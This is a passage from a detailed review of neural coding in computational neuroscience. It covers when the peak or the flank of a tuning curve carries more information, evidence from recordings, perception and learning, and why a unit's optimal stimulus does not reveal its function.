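To find the boundary between fine and coarse tasks, Yarrow and Seriès varied the separation between two stimuli encoded by a population of 81 neurons. For peaked tuning curves, the best-encoded stimulus moved from the flanks to the peak when the two stimuli were about one flank width apart. They define flank width as the curve's height above background divided by its steepest slope. For a Gaussian this is 1.65σ, or 33 degrees when σ is 20 degrees. Tasks with three or four evenly spaced choices include some wider separations, which favour the peak. For example,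 three orientations spaced 25 degrees apart put the outer two 50 degrees apart.

### Ramps, plateaus and informative silence

The strongest responses of a unit with an S-shaped tuning curve may not be informative at all, because many stimuli may lie on the plateau at the top of the curve.

The simplest case is a counting time so short that the unit fires one spike or none. If p is the probability of a spike,

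SSI = p·i(1) + (1 − p)·i(0),

which is a straight-line function of p. Its highest value must lie where a spike is either most likely or least likely, and never in between. For a narrow peaked curve, a spike is usually more informative than silence because few stimuli are likely to evoke one, so the peak wins. For an S-shaped curve, Yarrow and Seriès found that the SSI almost followed the tuning curve itself when the counting time was 5 milliseconds.

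With somewhat longer counting times, very low counts also became informative. Counts could then distinguish the plateau from the low end of the curve, but an intermediate count could have come from almost any stimulus, so the SSI was lowest on the flank. If the plateau covered more of the stimulus range than the low end did, low counts narrowed down the stimulus more than high ones, so the best-encoded stimuli were those that barely drove the unit. With even longer counting times, the flank was encoded best, as Fisher information predicts.

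In larger populations, the stimulus each neuron encoded best also moved to the flank of its tuning curve. About 100 neurons were enough for this when spikes were counted for around 100 milliseconds. But when a task involved only two widely separated stimuli, each neuron was most informative about stimuli at one end of the flank, where the curve begins to rise or levels off.

At the flank, a single S-shaped unit provided about one bit more than a comparable peaked unit, whose response doesn't reveal which side of its optimum the stimulus is on. Yarrow and Seriès use this ambiguity to help explain why the peak can be more informative, but Butts and Goldman point out that it doesn't affect the SSI, because the missing bit is part of the uncertainty both before and after any response. The transition therefore depends on how widely the possible stimuli are spread within one side, not on confusion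 between the sides.

### Recordings from rat auditory cortex

The evidence described so far comes from models, some of which use values from earlier recordings. Montgomery and Wehr (2010), in *Auditory Cortical Neurons Convey Maximal Stimulus-Specific Information at Their Best Frequency*, calculated the SSI from recordings in rats and found that auditory cortical neurons were most informative about the tone frequency that made them fire most.

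In *Encoding Schemes in Rat Primary Auditory Cortex*, a student-journal report from the same laboratory, Montgomery tried to move the best-encoded frequency to the flanks by using louder tones, reasoning that they would raise the response relative to the noise. The experiment used 25-millisecond tones at 22 frequencies from 1 to 32 kHz and four intensities from 20 to 80 decibels, with spikes counted over 100 milliseconds. The shift seemed to occur at 35 of 126 recording sites, mostly with the loudest tones, but it did not hold up at any site when Montgomery split the data in half to check.

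Montgomery concluded that responses to tone frequency in this area are very noisy, which fits the theory. Many neurons in the auditory cortex respond to a tone with one spike or none, which would rule out a flank advantage for a neuron considered alone. However, each electrode picked up several neurons, so the results may not hold for individual neurons. The tones were also about a quarter of an octave apart, so the experiment could not show how well the responses distinguish tones closer in frequency.

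The analysis also treated each site in isolation. In the cricket model, a neuron considered alone could be most informative about stimuli near its peak and still add the most information to the population about stimuli away from it. The same could be true in the rat's auditory cortex, which has many more neurons than the model's four. The recordings are good evidence that the peak can be the most informative part of a real tuning curve, but weaker evidence about what each neuron contributes to hearing.

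*Neural Response Reliability as a Marker of the Transition of Neural Codes* examines how reliably one can decode neurons' responses at each sound frequency. In the auditory nerve, reliability peaked at a neuron's best frequency. This pattern faded at later stages, and in the primary auditory cortex reliability was instead biased towards lower frequencies. Reliability and SSI measure different things, so the studies do not directly contradict each other, but the result from rats may not hold for every measure of information.

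### Why SSI and Fisher information disagree

Fisher information depends only on how the response behaves close to one stimulus. The SSI depends on every stimulus that could have produced the same response, including distant ones. Yarrow compares them with a formula that Nicolas Brunel and Jean-Pierre Nadal published in 1998. If an observer's errors are normally distributed with a variance of 1/I(θ), where I(θ) is the Fisher information, their entropy is

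½ log₂(2πe/I(θ)).

Subtracting this from the initial entropy gives the information gained. For the population of 18 cells with a threshold of 1.8 degrees, and 180 degrees of equally common orientations, that is 7.5 − 2.9 = 4.6 bits. But for one cell at its optimum, I(θ) is zero, so the formula gives an infinite error and an infinite loss of information. This is impossible, because the observer already knew the orientation to within 180 degrees. A high count from that cell shows roughly where in this range the orientation lies, which Fisher information does not measure.

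In a large population, other neurons can already narrow the orientation down to a few degrees. A strong response from a neuron at its peak then adds little, but a neuron responding on the flank of its tuning curve can still improve the estimate. The marginal SSI and Fisher information therefore agree when there are enough neurons.

The SSI also depends on how often each stimulus occurs, and it can be negative. Suppose one stimulus occurs 90 per cent of the time and another 10 per cent, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. If the rare stimulus appears and a weak response makes the two equally probable, the entropy rises to 1 bit. The specific information is then −0.53 bits, although the correct stimulus has become five times as probable. Yarrow also tested a measure based on the change in the probability of the correct stimulus, by which this response is informative. With this measure, the best-encoded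 stimulus still moved from flank to peak, but at a somewhat higher noise level.

### When the flanks carry more

For a unit with a peaked tuning curve, the claim that the flanks carry more information than the peak is true in two situations:

- **The task is fine discrimination.** The stimuli to be separated are less than about one flank width apart, and the observer already knows that no others will occur. The claim then holds at any noise level.
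- **Many stimuli are possible, but the responses are precise enough to show roughly which one is present.** A single neuron needs a high spike count and little background firing. A population of more than about 50 neurons can meet this condition within tens of milliseconds.

The peak of a tuning curve is more informative when the task is to tell very different stimuli apart. It is also more informative when many stimuli are possible and either the observer has few neurons or spikes to work with or background firing is high.

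Cortical areas contain far more than 50 neurons, which suggests that the flanks are more informative, but it is unclear how many of those neurons contribute to a decision. Butts and Goldman cite estimates that range from four neurons, for telling opposite directions apart, to more than 100. Shared noise can also make a large population behave like a much smaller one. Yarrow and Seriès leave open whether the brain ever estimates a stimulus under conditions that favour the peak. With hundreds of neurons, the peak would be more informative only if responses were extremely noisy or counting times were very short, and the brain may need longer than that just to detect a stimulus.

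## Evidence from perception, learning and behaviour

A neuron can carry information that the brain never uses. Neurons may best distinguish two similar stimuli that fall on the flanks of their tuning curves, but an animal could still judge those stimuli from the neurons that fire most and be less accurate than its neurons allow. Researchers have investigated which neurons animals and people rely on by disturbing some neurons, comparing the activity of others with the animal's choices, and looking for side effects in perception.

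### Tiring out some of the neurons

People can distinguish gratings whose orientations differ by only 0.3 to 0.5 degrees, although cortical cells respond over a range of 10 to 25 degrees. In *Integration of sensory evidence in motion discrimination*, Jazayeri and Movshon (2007) cite an adaptation experiment by Regan and Beverley (1985) to support the view that fine judgements depend on neurons tuned to one side of the stimulus. Staring at a high-contrast grating temporarily reduces the responses of neurons tuned to its orientation. If people relied on their most active neurons, adaptation should most impair judgements around the adapted orientation.

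Regan and Beverley found that adapting to a grating made people worse at discriminating gratings tilted about 10 to 20 degrees from it, but hardly affected their ability to detect them. For gratings parallel to the adapting one, detection got worse and discrimination improved.

The 18-cell population from the discussion of Fisher information behaves in much the same way. The table shows what happens if adaptation halves the responses of the three cells tuned within 10 degrees of the adapting grating.

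| Angle between test and adapting gratings | Fall in the population's spikes | Rise in the smallest detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 28% | 2% |
| 20° | 18% | 9% |
| 30° | 11% | 11% |
| 60° | 1% | 2% |

The total number of spikes, which matters for detection, falls most at the adapted orientation. Discrimination worsens most at orientations 20 to 30 degrees away, which fall on the flanks of the weakened cells' tuning curves.

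The example does not produce the improvement that Regan and Beverley found for parallel gratings. Real adaptation also changes tuning as well as weakening responses. In monkey V1, brief exposure to one orientation broadens the tuning of some neurons and shifts their preferred orientations. Some of the harm to discrimination may therefore come from these changes rather than from the loss of spikes on the flanks.

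### Hidden motion

Jazayeri and Movshon disturbed neurons more subtly, by adding motion that people could not see. Their volunteers watched a field of moving dots for one second. In the coarse task, they decided whether the dots were moving left or right, and in the fine task, whether they were moving 10 degrees to the left or right of straight up. Up to a quarter of the dots moved together in one of the two directions, and most of the rest moved at random.

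On many trials, a few dots also moved together in some other direction. Jazayeri and Movshon chose the number of these dots for each person so that, in a separate test, the person detected their motion no more than 60 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. Three people did each task, and one of them did both. Each person completed about 5,000 trials.

The hidden motion biased people's choices without changing their sensitivity to the visible motion. In the coarse task, it had the most effect when its direction was close to left or right, and the least when it was up or down. In the fine task, the most effective directions were 30 to 60 degrees from straight up. Hidden motion in these directions biased choices more than the same amount of motion in the judged directions would have.

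Jazayeri and Movshon concluded that neurons tuned well away from the judged directions had the most influence on fine decisions. But they controlled the direction of the motion, not which neurons responded to it. Suppose an observer compares just two neurons, one tuned to each judged direction, and both have Gaussian tuning curves with a σ of 45 degrees and a peak of 40 spikes/s. If hidden motion added to their responses, motion 10 degrees from straight up would change the difference between them by 4 spikes/s, and motion 45 degrees away would change it by 11. This observer ignores every neuron tuned further away, but would still be swayed most by motion in the range that Jazayeri and Movshon found.

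They considered the possibility that people use only the neurons tuned to the two alternatives, but rejected it because it would waste information and conflicts with recordings from monkeys. The case that people use off-target neurons therefore depends heavily on those recordings.

### Neurons that predict a monkey's choices

The recordings come from the middle temporal area (MT), where most neurons respond more to motion in some directions than in others. When the motion is weak, a monkey gives different answers to the same stimulus on different trials, and the neurons' spike counts vary too. Physiologists can therefore test whether a neuron tends to fire more on trials when the monkey chooses that neuron's preferred direction.

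Choice probability is the usual measure of how a neuron's firing relates to a monkey's choices. For two trials with the same stimulus but different choices, it is the probability that the neuron fired more on the trial when the monkey chose the neuron's preferred direction. A value of 0.5 means that the neuron's firing has no relation to the choice. *A relationship between behavioral choice and the visual responses of neurons* reports that the firing of MT neurons predicted choices in this way, although the relationship was modest on average.

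The neurons that best predict a monkey's choices depend on the task. According to Jazayeri and Movshon's review, when monkeys judged opposite directions of motion, neurons tuned to those directions predicted their choices better than neurons tuned at right angles to them. When Purushothaman and Bradley (2005) recorded MT neurons while monkeys judged small differences in direction, the best predictors preferred directions quite far from both alternatives. In theory, such neurons are also the most useful for fine judgements. In Teng and Levy's simulation of a fine motion task, for example, the most useful neurons preferred directions about 70 degrees from the judged ones.

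Britten, Shadlen and colleagues (1992), in *The analysis of visual motion*, explain why an animal's performance should depend on which neurons inform its judgement. The animal will do much worse than its most sensitive neurons would allow if insensitive ones also influence the judgement. By pooling many sensitive neurons, it can average out some of their noise and may do better than any one of them. When the task is to tell similar stimuli apart, neurons at the peak of their tuning curves are insensitive, even though they fire the most.

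### Correlation with choice and proof of use

A neuron can predict choices without influencing them, because it shares noise with neurons that do. Suppose the brain bases its decision on a weighted sum of responses, with the weights listed in **w**, and let C again be the covariance matrix of the responses. The correlation between neuron k's response and the weighted sum is

(C**w**)ₖ / √(Cₖₖ · **w**ᵀC**w**).

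The neuron's own weight contributes only one term to (C**w**)ₖ, and the others come from the neurons with which it shares noise.

For example, suppose the brain adds up 100 neurons with equal weights, equal variances and a noise correlation of 0.2 between every pair. Each neuron's response has a correlation of 0.46 with the sum. A neuron with the same noise correlation to the others but a weight of zero has a correlation of 0.44 with the sum, so an experimenter could not realistically tell it from the neurons that are used. Without shared noise, the correlations would be 0.10 for each neuron in the sum and zero for the unused one.

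The best possible weighted sum has weights C⁻¹**f**′, where **f**′ lists the neurons' slopes. With these weights, the formula gives each neuron a correlation with the decision of √(Iₖ/I), ignoring its sign, where Iₖ is the neuron's own information about a small change in the stimulus and I is the population's. In the 18-cell population, the correlation would be 0.38 for a cell whose optimum is 30 degrees from the stimulus, 0.21 for one 10 degrees away, and zero for one whose optimum matches the stimulus. Purushothaman and Bradley's result therefore fits an efficient readout, but other readouts could produce a similar pattern if the neurons share noise in the right way.

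Training may make this problem worse. Liu and colleagues found that the information in V4 neurons became more redundant as monkeys learned an orientation task, so the neurons a trained monkey doesn't use for the task may increasingly resemble the ones it does use.

Researchers have long debated whether choice probability arises because the neurons influence the decision or because decision-making elsewhere in the brain influences the neurons. Laamerad, Liu and Pack (2023) show in *Decision-related activity and movement selection in primate visual cortex* that choice probability in MT can also reflect the movement the monkey uses to report its answer. If a monkey always moves one way to answer "right" and another way to answer "left", a neuron affected by the movement will appear to predict the decision.

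Stimulating neurons gives more direct evidence that their signals are used. Ditterich, Mazurek and Shadlen (2003), in *Microstimulation of visual cortex affects the speed of perceptual decisions*, passed small currents through an electrode in MT on half of the trials while monkeys judged whether motion was in the neurons' preferred direction or the opposite one. The stimulation changed how quickly the monkeys decided, so signals in MT can influence decisions, but the task was coarse. Testing the flanks of the tuning curves would mean stimulating neurons tuned perhaps 60 degrees from the boundary while the monkey made a fine judgement.

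Even stimulation leaves some doubt about how the brain normally combines MT responses. Jazayeri and Movshon point out that nobody knows what stimulation makes the animal perceive, and that it might create an impression of motion on its own. Earlier experiments had also suggested that the rule for combining responses depends on the task. When monkeys followed a moving target with their eyes, they seemed to average the preferred directions of the active neurons, but in discrimination tasks their choices seemed to follow the preferred direction of the most active group.

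### Errors in perceived direction

If people give extra weight to neurons tuned away from a boundary, this might distort what they see. Jazayeri and Movshon (2007) tested for this in *A new perceptual illusion reveals mechanisms of sensory decoding*. Six people watched moving dots for a second and reported whether the direction was clockwise or anticlockwise of a boundary marked by a bar. The direction was always within 22 degrees of the boundary, and only 3, 6 or 12 per cent of the dots moved together. On about 30 per cent of trials, chosen unpredictably, people then turned a line to show the exact direction they had seen. Each person completed roughly 8,000 trials.

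People's estimates of the dots' direction were too far from the boundary, on the side they had just chosen. The error was largest when few dots moved together or when the true direction was close to the boundary. People also chose the wrong side most often in these conditions.

To explain the error, Jazayeri and Movshon modelled the evidence about direction as a Gaussian centred on the true direction, with a spread estimated from each person's clockwise and anticlockwise choices. They multiplied it by a weighting profile that was highest some way to either side of the boundary, and took the peak of the product as the estimate. For instance, if the evidence is centred 5 degrees clockwise with a standard deviation of s degrees, and the weight at a clockwise angle θ is proportional to θ·exp(−θ/30), the product is

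exp(−(θ − 5)²/2s²) · θ·exp(−θ/30).

This weighting profile peaks at 30 degrees. The product peaks at 11 degrees when s is 10 degrees, and at 16 degrees when s is 20 degrees. Weaker evidence gives the weights more influence, so the estimate moves further from the true direction. One weighting profile per person was enough to fit that person's errors at every direction and strength of motion, and all six people had similar profiles.

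A second experiment changed only the judgement. Two other people saw motion within 22 degrees of the bar or within 22 degrees of the opposite direction, and reported whether it was towards the bar or away from it. Unlike in the first experiment, their estimates did not shift away from the bar and, if anything, shifted towards it. This is hard to explain if the bar had altered the responses of sensory neurons in the first experiment, because both experiments used the same bar and the same motion.

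Jazayeri and Movshon also considered whether people saw the direction correctly and then adjusted their answer to agree with their earlier choice. A simple adjustment of this kind would not explain why the error depended on the strength and direction of the motion. They argued that any adjustment complicated enough to fit the data would have to involve much the same calculation as their model.

However, the error can also arise without weighting off-target neurons. Stocker and Simoncelli (2008), in *A Bayesian Model of Conditioned Perception*, argue that people often evaluate evidence under several hypotheses about what produced it. Suppose someone decides that the motion was clockwise and then makes the best estimate consistent with that decision. If every direction from 0 to 22 degrees clockwise is equally likely, and the evidence is centred on 5 degrees with a standard deviation of 10,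 the average of the remaining possibilities is 9 degrees. In the coarse task, deciding that the motion was "towards the bar" leaves directions on both sides of the bar, and the same calculation gives 4 degrees, slightly closer to the bar than the evidence. Committing to a choice could therefore explain the direction of the error in both experiments, if not its size. Neither explanation requires people to be aware of the bias.

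People may not always weight sensory responses optimally. In *A new perceptual bias reveals suboptimal population decoding of sensory responses*, Putzeys, Bethge and colleagues (2012) note that several studies had reported optimal decoding in two-choice tasks, but they interpret a different bias as evidence against optimal decoding.

### Where attention raises responses

Attention to a feature increases the responses of some neurons relative to others, so it may reveal which neurons the brain relies on. In *Search goal tunes visual features optimally*, Navalpakkam and Itti (2007) derived which neurons should be strengthened when a target is surrounded by distractors. They found that the best ones sometimes prefer a feature that the target does not have, whereas the traditional view is that attention strengthens neurons tuned to the target.

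In a search for a line tilted 10 degrees among vertical lines, a neuron tuned to the target, with a σ of 20 degrees and a peak of 40 spikes/s, would fire at 40 spikes/s for the target and 35 for a distractor. A neuron with the same σ and peak but tuned to 30 degrees would fire at 24 for the target and 13 for a distractor. Its response to the target is weaker but much easier to distinguish from its response to a distractor. Strengthening this neuron would make the target stand out more, even though it responds best to an orientation that appears nowhere in the display. Navalpakkam and Itti also tested people and found evidence that they use this strategy. They concluded that always strengthening the target's own features is neither the best approach nor what people do.

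Kozyrev, Daliri and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic deployment of feature-based attentional gain in primate visual cortex*, looked for the same effect in single neurons. They showed two monkeys a pair of neighbouring dot patterns that moved in directions 120 degrees apart within an MT neuron's receptive field. In one condition the monkeys had to detect a brief change in one of the patterns, and in another a dimming of the spot they were looking at. The researchers recorded 113 neurons and analysed the 89 that were clearly tuned to both patterns.

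Attention to one pattern, the target, raised the responses of neurons tuned near its direction by about 22 to 26 per cent. In a model fitted to all 89 neurons, the largest increase was about 42 degrees from the target's direction, on the side away from the distracting pattern. With a different model of attention, the figure was about 35 degrees.

The average combines neurons that attention affected differently. Among the 74 neurons whose fits gave a reliable position, attention had its greatest effect close to the target's direction in 30, on the side away from the distractor in 27, and on the side facing the distractor in 17. Kozyrev and colleagues attributed these differences to changes in the monkeys' strategies. In support of this, neurons recorded at the same time tended to fall into the same group or neighbouring ones. The monkeys seemed faster and more accurate when they directed attention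 away from the distractor, but the differences were not statistically significant.

Kozyrev and colleagues interpret the result as attention to the neurons that best discriminate the target's direction. But in about a third of the data, the monkeys had to detect a change in the target's speed instead of its direction, and attention had the same effect. This does not fit the interpretation well, because neurons on the flanks of their direction tuning curves have no obvious advantage for judging speed. Moving attention away from the distractor could help keep the patterns apart in either task, which would be closer to Navalpakkam and Itti's theory than to the theory of fine discrimination. The direction changes were also large, at 45 degrees.

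In people, too, strengthening the target's own feature may not be enough. *Parallel gain modulation mechanisms set the resolution of color selectivity*, a study of attention to colour in the human visual cortex, describes this as ineffective when someone has to choose among very similar values.

### What practice changes

Months of practice can greatly improve fine judgements. If the brain uses the flanks of tuning curves for these judgements, practice might make the flanks steeper or lead later brain areas to give them more weight. The two leading experiments on monkeys support different answers.

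Schoups, Vogels and colleagues (2001), in *Practising orientation identification improves orientation coding in V1 neurons*, compared V1 neurons trained in an orientation task with untrained neurons. Practice made tuning curves steeper at the trained orientation, but only in the neurons most likely to signal the orientation the monkey was identifying. There was no change at orientations the monkey had not practised. For example, if noise stays the same, a 20 per cent steeper slope gives 44 per cent more Fisher information and lowers the smallest detectable difference by 17 per cent.

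*Physiological correlates of perceptual learning in monkey V1 and V2* (2002), by Ghose and colleagues, reports on monkeys that practised orientation discrimination for more than six months. Their thresholds became much better than those of untrained monkeys or people. Yet V1 and V2 neurons covering the practised part of the visual field were almost indistinguishable from those covering an unpractised part. The main difference was that slightly fewer neurons covering the practised part had their optimum near the trained orientation, so the V1 population responded a little less to it.

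This change should do little harm, because only a few neurons were lost and neurons at their peak add little to fine judgements. Judging a neuron's usefulness by its optimum would wrongly predict that the monkeys got worse. The change was also too small to explain their improvement. Ghose and colleagues' models suggest that the monkeys instead learned to select and combine the unchanged signals from V1 and V2 in a way suited to the task.

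The improvement was specific to the trained orientation but largely carried over to other parts of the visual field. This supports their explanation, because each V1 neuron covers only a small patch of the field, and a change confined to neurons covering the trained patch would not help elsewhere. Other experiments have found training effects in V4, and generally smaller and less consistent ones in V1. Schoups and Ghose may both be right if practice changes the neurons and their readout to different degrees in different tasks.

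A change in tuning also does not prove that the animal uses it. A side effect on behaviour is better evidence. Neuroscience News' *Spot the Difference* describes an example from Schumacher and colleagues' work on tree shrews, small mammals related to primates. As the animals learned to discriminate similar orientations, their V1 neurons became better at separating them because the tuning of task-relevant neurons changed. The changes lasted and led to predictable biases in the animals' later behaviour. Those biases would be hard to predict from the altered tuning if the behaviour did not depend on those neurons.

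### Bats that aim to one side of a target

Egyptian fruit bats face a similar choice between peak and flank when they point their sonar. They find objects in the dark by clicking their tongues and listening for echoes. The beam of sound is strongest in the middle and fades towards the edges, so a plot of its strength against angle resembles a neuron's tuning curve.

Yovel, Falk and colleagues (2010), in *Optimal Localization by Pointing Off Axis*, trained bats to locate a target in complete darkness and measured where they aimed their sonar beams. The bats had to land on a black sphere placed at random in a large room, according to the Weizmann Institute's *Aiming to the Side*. Two infrared cameras tracked their flight. Twenty microphones around the room recorded the shape and direction of the beam, according to innovations report.

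The bats click in pairs, and they aimed their beams alternately to the left and right of the sphere. This pointed the inner edge of each beam at the sphere, where the beam's intensity changes most steeply, rather than the centre. Yovel and colleagues calculated that this is the best way to locate a target, but that it makes the target harder to detect.

A Gaussian beam with a σ of 30 degrees shows the trade-off. If the bat points straight at the target and the target moves 5 degrees either way, the sound reaching it weakens by just over 1 per cent. If the bat points 30 degrees to one side, the sound at the target is only 61 per cent as strong as it could be. But a 5-degree movement then changes that figure to 71 or 51 per cent, depending on the direction. If the bat aims its second click to the other side, the second echo changes in the opposite way. By comparing the two echoes, the bat could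 tell a sideways movement from a change in distance, which would weaken or strengthen both.

The tuning curves of the guinea pig's sound-delay neurons are also steepest near straight ahead, but the animal cannot move those slopes at will, as a bat can when it aims its beam. The calculation by Yovel and colleagues implies that a bat should aim straight at a target it can barely hear, and to one side once the echo is strong enough.

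## Why the strongest stimulus does not reveal what a unit contributes

Calling a V1 cell an "edge detector" implies that edges drive the cell, that its activity carries information about edges, and that later stages of the brain use this activity to find edges. The optimal stimulus is evidence only about what drives the cell. A neuron's strongest response is not necessarily its most informative, since its Fisher information can be zero at the peak of its tuning curve, where it fires fastest. Even a complete response function would not show what later stages do with the activity, and an experimenter may know that an animal relies on a neuron without knowing what it relies on the neuron for.

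### Edge detectors in a network trained without edges

In the classic demonstration, *Network model of shape-from-shading*, Lehky and Sejnowski (1988) trained a small artificial network to infer how a surface curves from the shading in a picture of it. The network's units developed receptive fields similar to those of V1 neurons that physiologists commonly regarded as edge or bar detectors and that nobody had associated with shading.

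Sejnowski and Lehky (1987) had described the network in detail a year earlier, in *Neural Network Models of Visual Processing*. At any point on a surface, the curvature is greatest in one direction and smallest at right angles to it. The network had to output both curvatures and their orientation. It had 122 inputs in two overlapping hexagonal grids of 61. Each input compared the brightness at the centre of a small patch with the brightness around it, as cells in the retina do. One grid responded to bright centres and the other to dark ones.

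The inputs fed 27 hidden units, which fed 24 outputs arranged in four rows of six. The six outputs in each row responded most strongly to different orientations. Two rows responded to the greater curvature and two to the smaller, with one row in each pair for convex surfaces and one for concave.

Sejnowski and Lehky trained the network on 2,000 images of matte, curved surfaces that differed in curvature, orientation, position and lighting. A bump lit from above can look like a hollow lit from below, so they always placed the light somewhere above. They also left out all sharp boundaries, leaving shading as the only cue. After each image, a learning algorithm slightly adjusted the connections to bring the outputs closer to the correct values. After about 40,000 presentations, the outputs correlated with those values at 0.9 on average, and the network also worked on new images.

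Most of the hidden units developed oriented receptive fields like those of simple cells, so a bar of light in the right place would excite them. The output units resembled some complex cells. When Sejnowski and Lehky tested them with bars, each output preferred one orientation, responded equally well to its best bar anywhere in its receptive field, and responded less when the bar was too long. The designers had chosen what these outputs would signal, yet a physiologist recording from them could have taken them for bar detectors.

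Sejnowski and Lehky examined a hidden unit's outgoing connections, which they called its projective field, to find out what the unit did. Some hidden units mainly affected which orientation the outputs signalled, while others mainly affected the curvature signal, for example by strongly inhibiting the outputs for convex surfaces whatever their orientation. A few units with circular receptive fields helped distinguish the greater curvature from the smaller.

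A unit's incoming connections don't determine what it contributes, because its contribution also depends on its outgoing weights. A hidden unit with response f(**x**) adds wₖ·f(**x**) to the input of output k, where wₖ is the weight of the connection between them. Suppose two hidden units have the same f, with a maximum of 1 for a vertical bar. One has weights of +2 to the convex outputs and −2 to the concave ones, while the other has weights of +2 to the outputs for vertical and −2 to those for horizontal. The two units respond identically to every image, but the first contributes to judging the sign of the curvature and the second to judging its orientation.

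The network shows that the receptive fields of V1 cells are compatible with computing curvature, but not that the cells compute it. Sejnowski and Lehky suggested testing whether they do by measuring how real neurons respond to shaded surfaces. They also noted that object boundaries are rare in images, although most V1 cells prefer bars and edges. The same cells respond more weakly to texture and gradual shading, and those weak responses could carry useful information about shape.

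Projective fields are also much harder to interpret in a brain. The network's designers had given every output a meaning, so a connection to it was easy to interpret. Neurons in the next stage of visual cortex have no assigned meanings, and they have projective fields of their own.

### Criteria for calling a response a representation

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence that a neural response r represents a feature s into four kinds. Three of them have formulas, in which H is entropy, I is information and n is some other feature of the stimulus:

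- Sensitivity, I(s; r)/H(s), is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes.
- Specificity, I(s; r)/H(r), is the share of the response's variability that the feature explains.
- Invariance, 1 − I(n; r | s)/H(r | s), is high when the other feature explains little of the variability that remains once s is known.
- Functionality means that later processes get their information about the feature from this response.

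A unit's optimal stimulus is mainly evidence about its sensitivity, and only weak evidence. If one stimulus evokes more spikes than the rest, the response must carry some information about which stimulus is present, but that information could concern any of the stimulus's properties.

Suppose an experimenter shows bars that are red or green and vertical or horizontal, with all four combinations equally common. The three units below each fire an average of two spikes to a red vertical bar, and no other bar evokes a higher average. Unit C responds to vertical bars with four spikes or none, at random.

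| | Unit A | Unit B | Unit C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes to red vertical | 2 | 2 | 4 or 0 |
| Spikes to green vertical | 1 | 0 | 4 or 0 |
| Spikes to red horizontal | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Spikes to green horizontal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitivity to orientation | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Specificity to orientation | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.38 |
| Invariance to colour | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Units A and B have the same optimal stimulus and the same response distribution, but unit A's spike count always reveals the bar's orientation and unit B's always reveals its colour. Only unit C responds the same way regardless of colour, yet it gives the least information about orientation.

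Pohl and colleagues use apples to show how an experimenter can pick the wrong feature. If all the ripe apples in an experiment are red and all the unripe ones green, a cell that responds to red will seem to represent ripeness. An optimal image can lead to the same mistake, because a picture of a ripe red apple has both properties. To avoid it, the experimenter can include ripe green apples and measure conditional sensitivity, I(s; r | n)/H(s | n), the fraction of uncertainty about ripeness that the response removes among apples of the same colour, which is zero for a cell that responds only to redness.

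Sensitivity alone is a weak criterion. Processing cannot add information about the stimulus, so the retina's output carries at least as much information about object category as any later area that depends on it. Later areas, however, respond more specifically to category and are more invariant to details such as an object's orientation. Pohl and colleagues therefore assess a response on each of the four criteria separately and do not combine them into a single score.

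Functionality differs from the other three because it is a causal claim. Pohl and colleagues give the example of an area that receives spillover from neurons that represent an apple's ripeness but plays no part in the decision to eat it. The area could still carry information about both the ripeness and the decision, just as an unused neuron can predict a monkey's choices. A unit's optimal stimulus cannot rule out this possibility either, because it does not show where the unit's signals go.

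### Different tuning with the same geometry

Later stages usually receive signals from many units, so what matters to them may be the pattern across the population. Kriegeskorte and Wei describe this pattern as a point in a space with one axis for each neuron. The distance between two stimuli is

d(θ₁, θ₂) = ‖**f**(θ₁) − **f**(θ₂)‖,

where **f**(θ) lists the average responses of all the neurons to stimulus θ. The set of all such distances is the population's geometry. If the noise is Gaussian, independent between neurons and equally large at every response level, the geometry determines how well an ideal observer can tell any two stimuli apart.

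The neurons' full tuning curves, not just their optimal stimuli, determine the geometry. Suppose two populations each have 18 neurons, all with the same peak rate. Both populations have the same set of optimal stimuli, spaced 10 degrees apart, but the tuning width σ is 10 degrees in one and 30 in the other. In the narrowly tuned population, the responses to two bars 30 degrees apart are 95 per cent as far from each other as the responses to two bars at right angles. In the broadly tuned population, the figure is 53 per cent. Kriegeskorte and Wei call the narrow kind a "splitter" code and the broad kind a "lumper" code.

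Populations with different tuning can also have the same geometry. Rotating all the points together leaves the distances between them unchanged but gives each neuron a new tuning curve, which is a weighted sum of the old ones. The table shows two units' responses to four stimuli, in spikes/s, before and after a rotation of 45 degrees about the point (20, 20).

| Stimulus | Original units | Rotated units |
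|---|---|---|
| P | 40, 20 | 34, 34 |
| Q | 20, 40 | 6, 34 |
| R | 0, 20 | 6, 6 |
| S | 20, 0 | 34, 6 |

Each original unit responds most strongly to a single stimulus, P for one and Q for the other. After the rotation, one unit responds equally to P and S, and the other equally to P and Q. But the responses to P and Q are 28 spikes/s apart in both populations, and the responses to P and R are 40 spikes/s apart. An observer who can weight both units freely will therefore do equally well with either pair of units.

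The equivalence depends on the noise. With Poisson spiking, a rotation that changes the firing rates also changes the noise, which can affect how easily an observer distinguishes the stimuli. The geometry also doesn't show how the information is distributed across neurons. A later cell connected only to the first unit could distinguish P from R in either population. In the original population, it could distinguish P from Q only if the difference between 40 and 20 spikes/s was large enough relative to the noise. After the rotation, it could do so more easily because the rates are 34 and 6 spikes/s. Kriegeskorte and Wei recommend studying both tuning and geometry.

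### Evidence that tuning is not arbitrary

If the geometry of a code were all that mattered, two brains or networks that learned the same task could end up with arbitrarily rotated versions of the same code. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, call this the arbitrary basis hypothesis and contrast it with the convergent basis hypothesis, which holds that individual units develop similar tuning. They compared image-recognition networks that differed in their random starting weights, architecture or training images, and found that the networks' units matched one another better than chance.

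Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, extended the comparison to recordings from several brain systems. An axis is privileged if it recurs across systems more than a randomly rotated axis would. They found consistent axes between individuals, between networks, and between brains and networks trained on the same sense. They also report that these axes need fewer active neurons and less wiring to later stages, neither of which geometry measures.

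Language models show a weaker version of the effect. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) examined 12 models. They matched each unit in one model to the unit in another whose responses to a set of sentences correlated best with its own, then measured the correlation on new sentences. They repeated this after rotating the axes at random, which preserves the geometry exactly. The average correlation fell only from 0.27 to 0.25, but it fell in all 12 pairs of models they compared.

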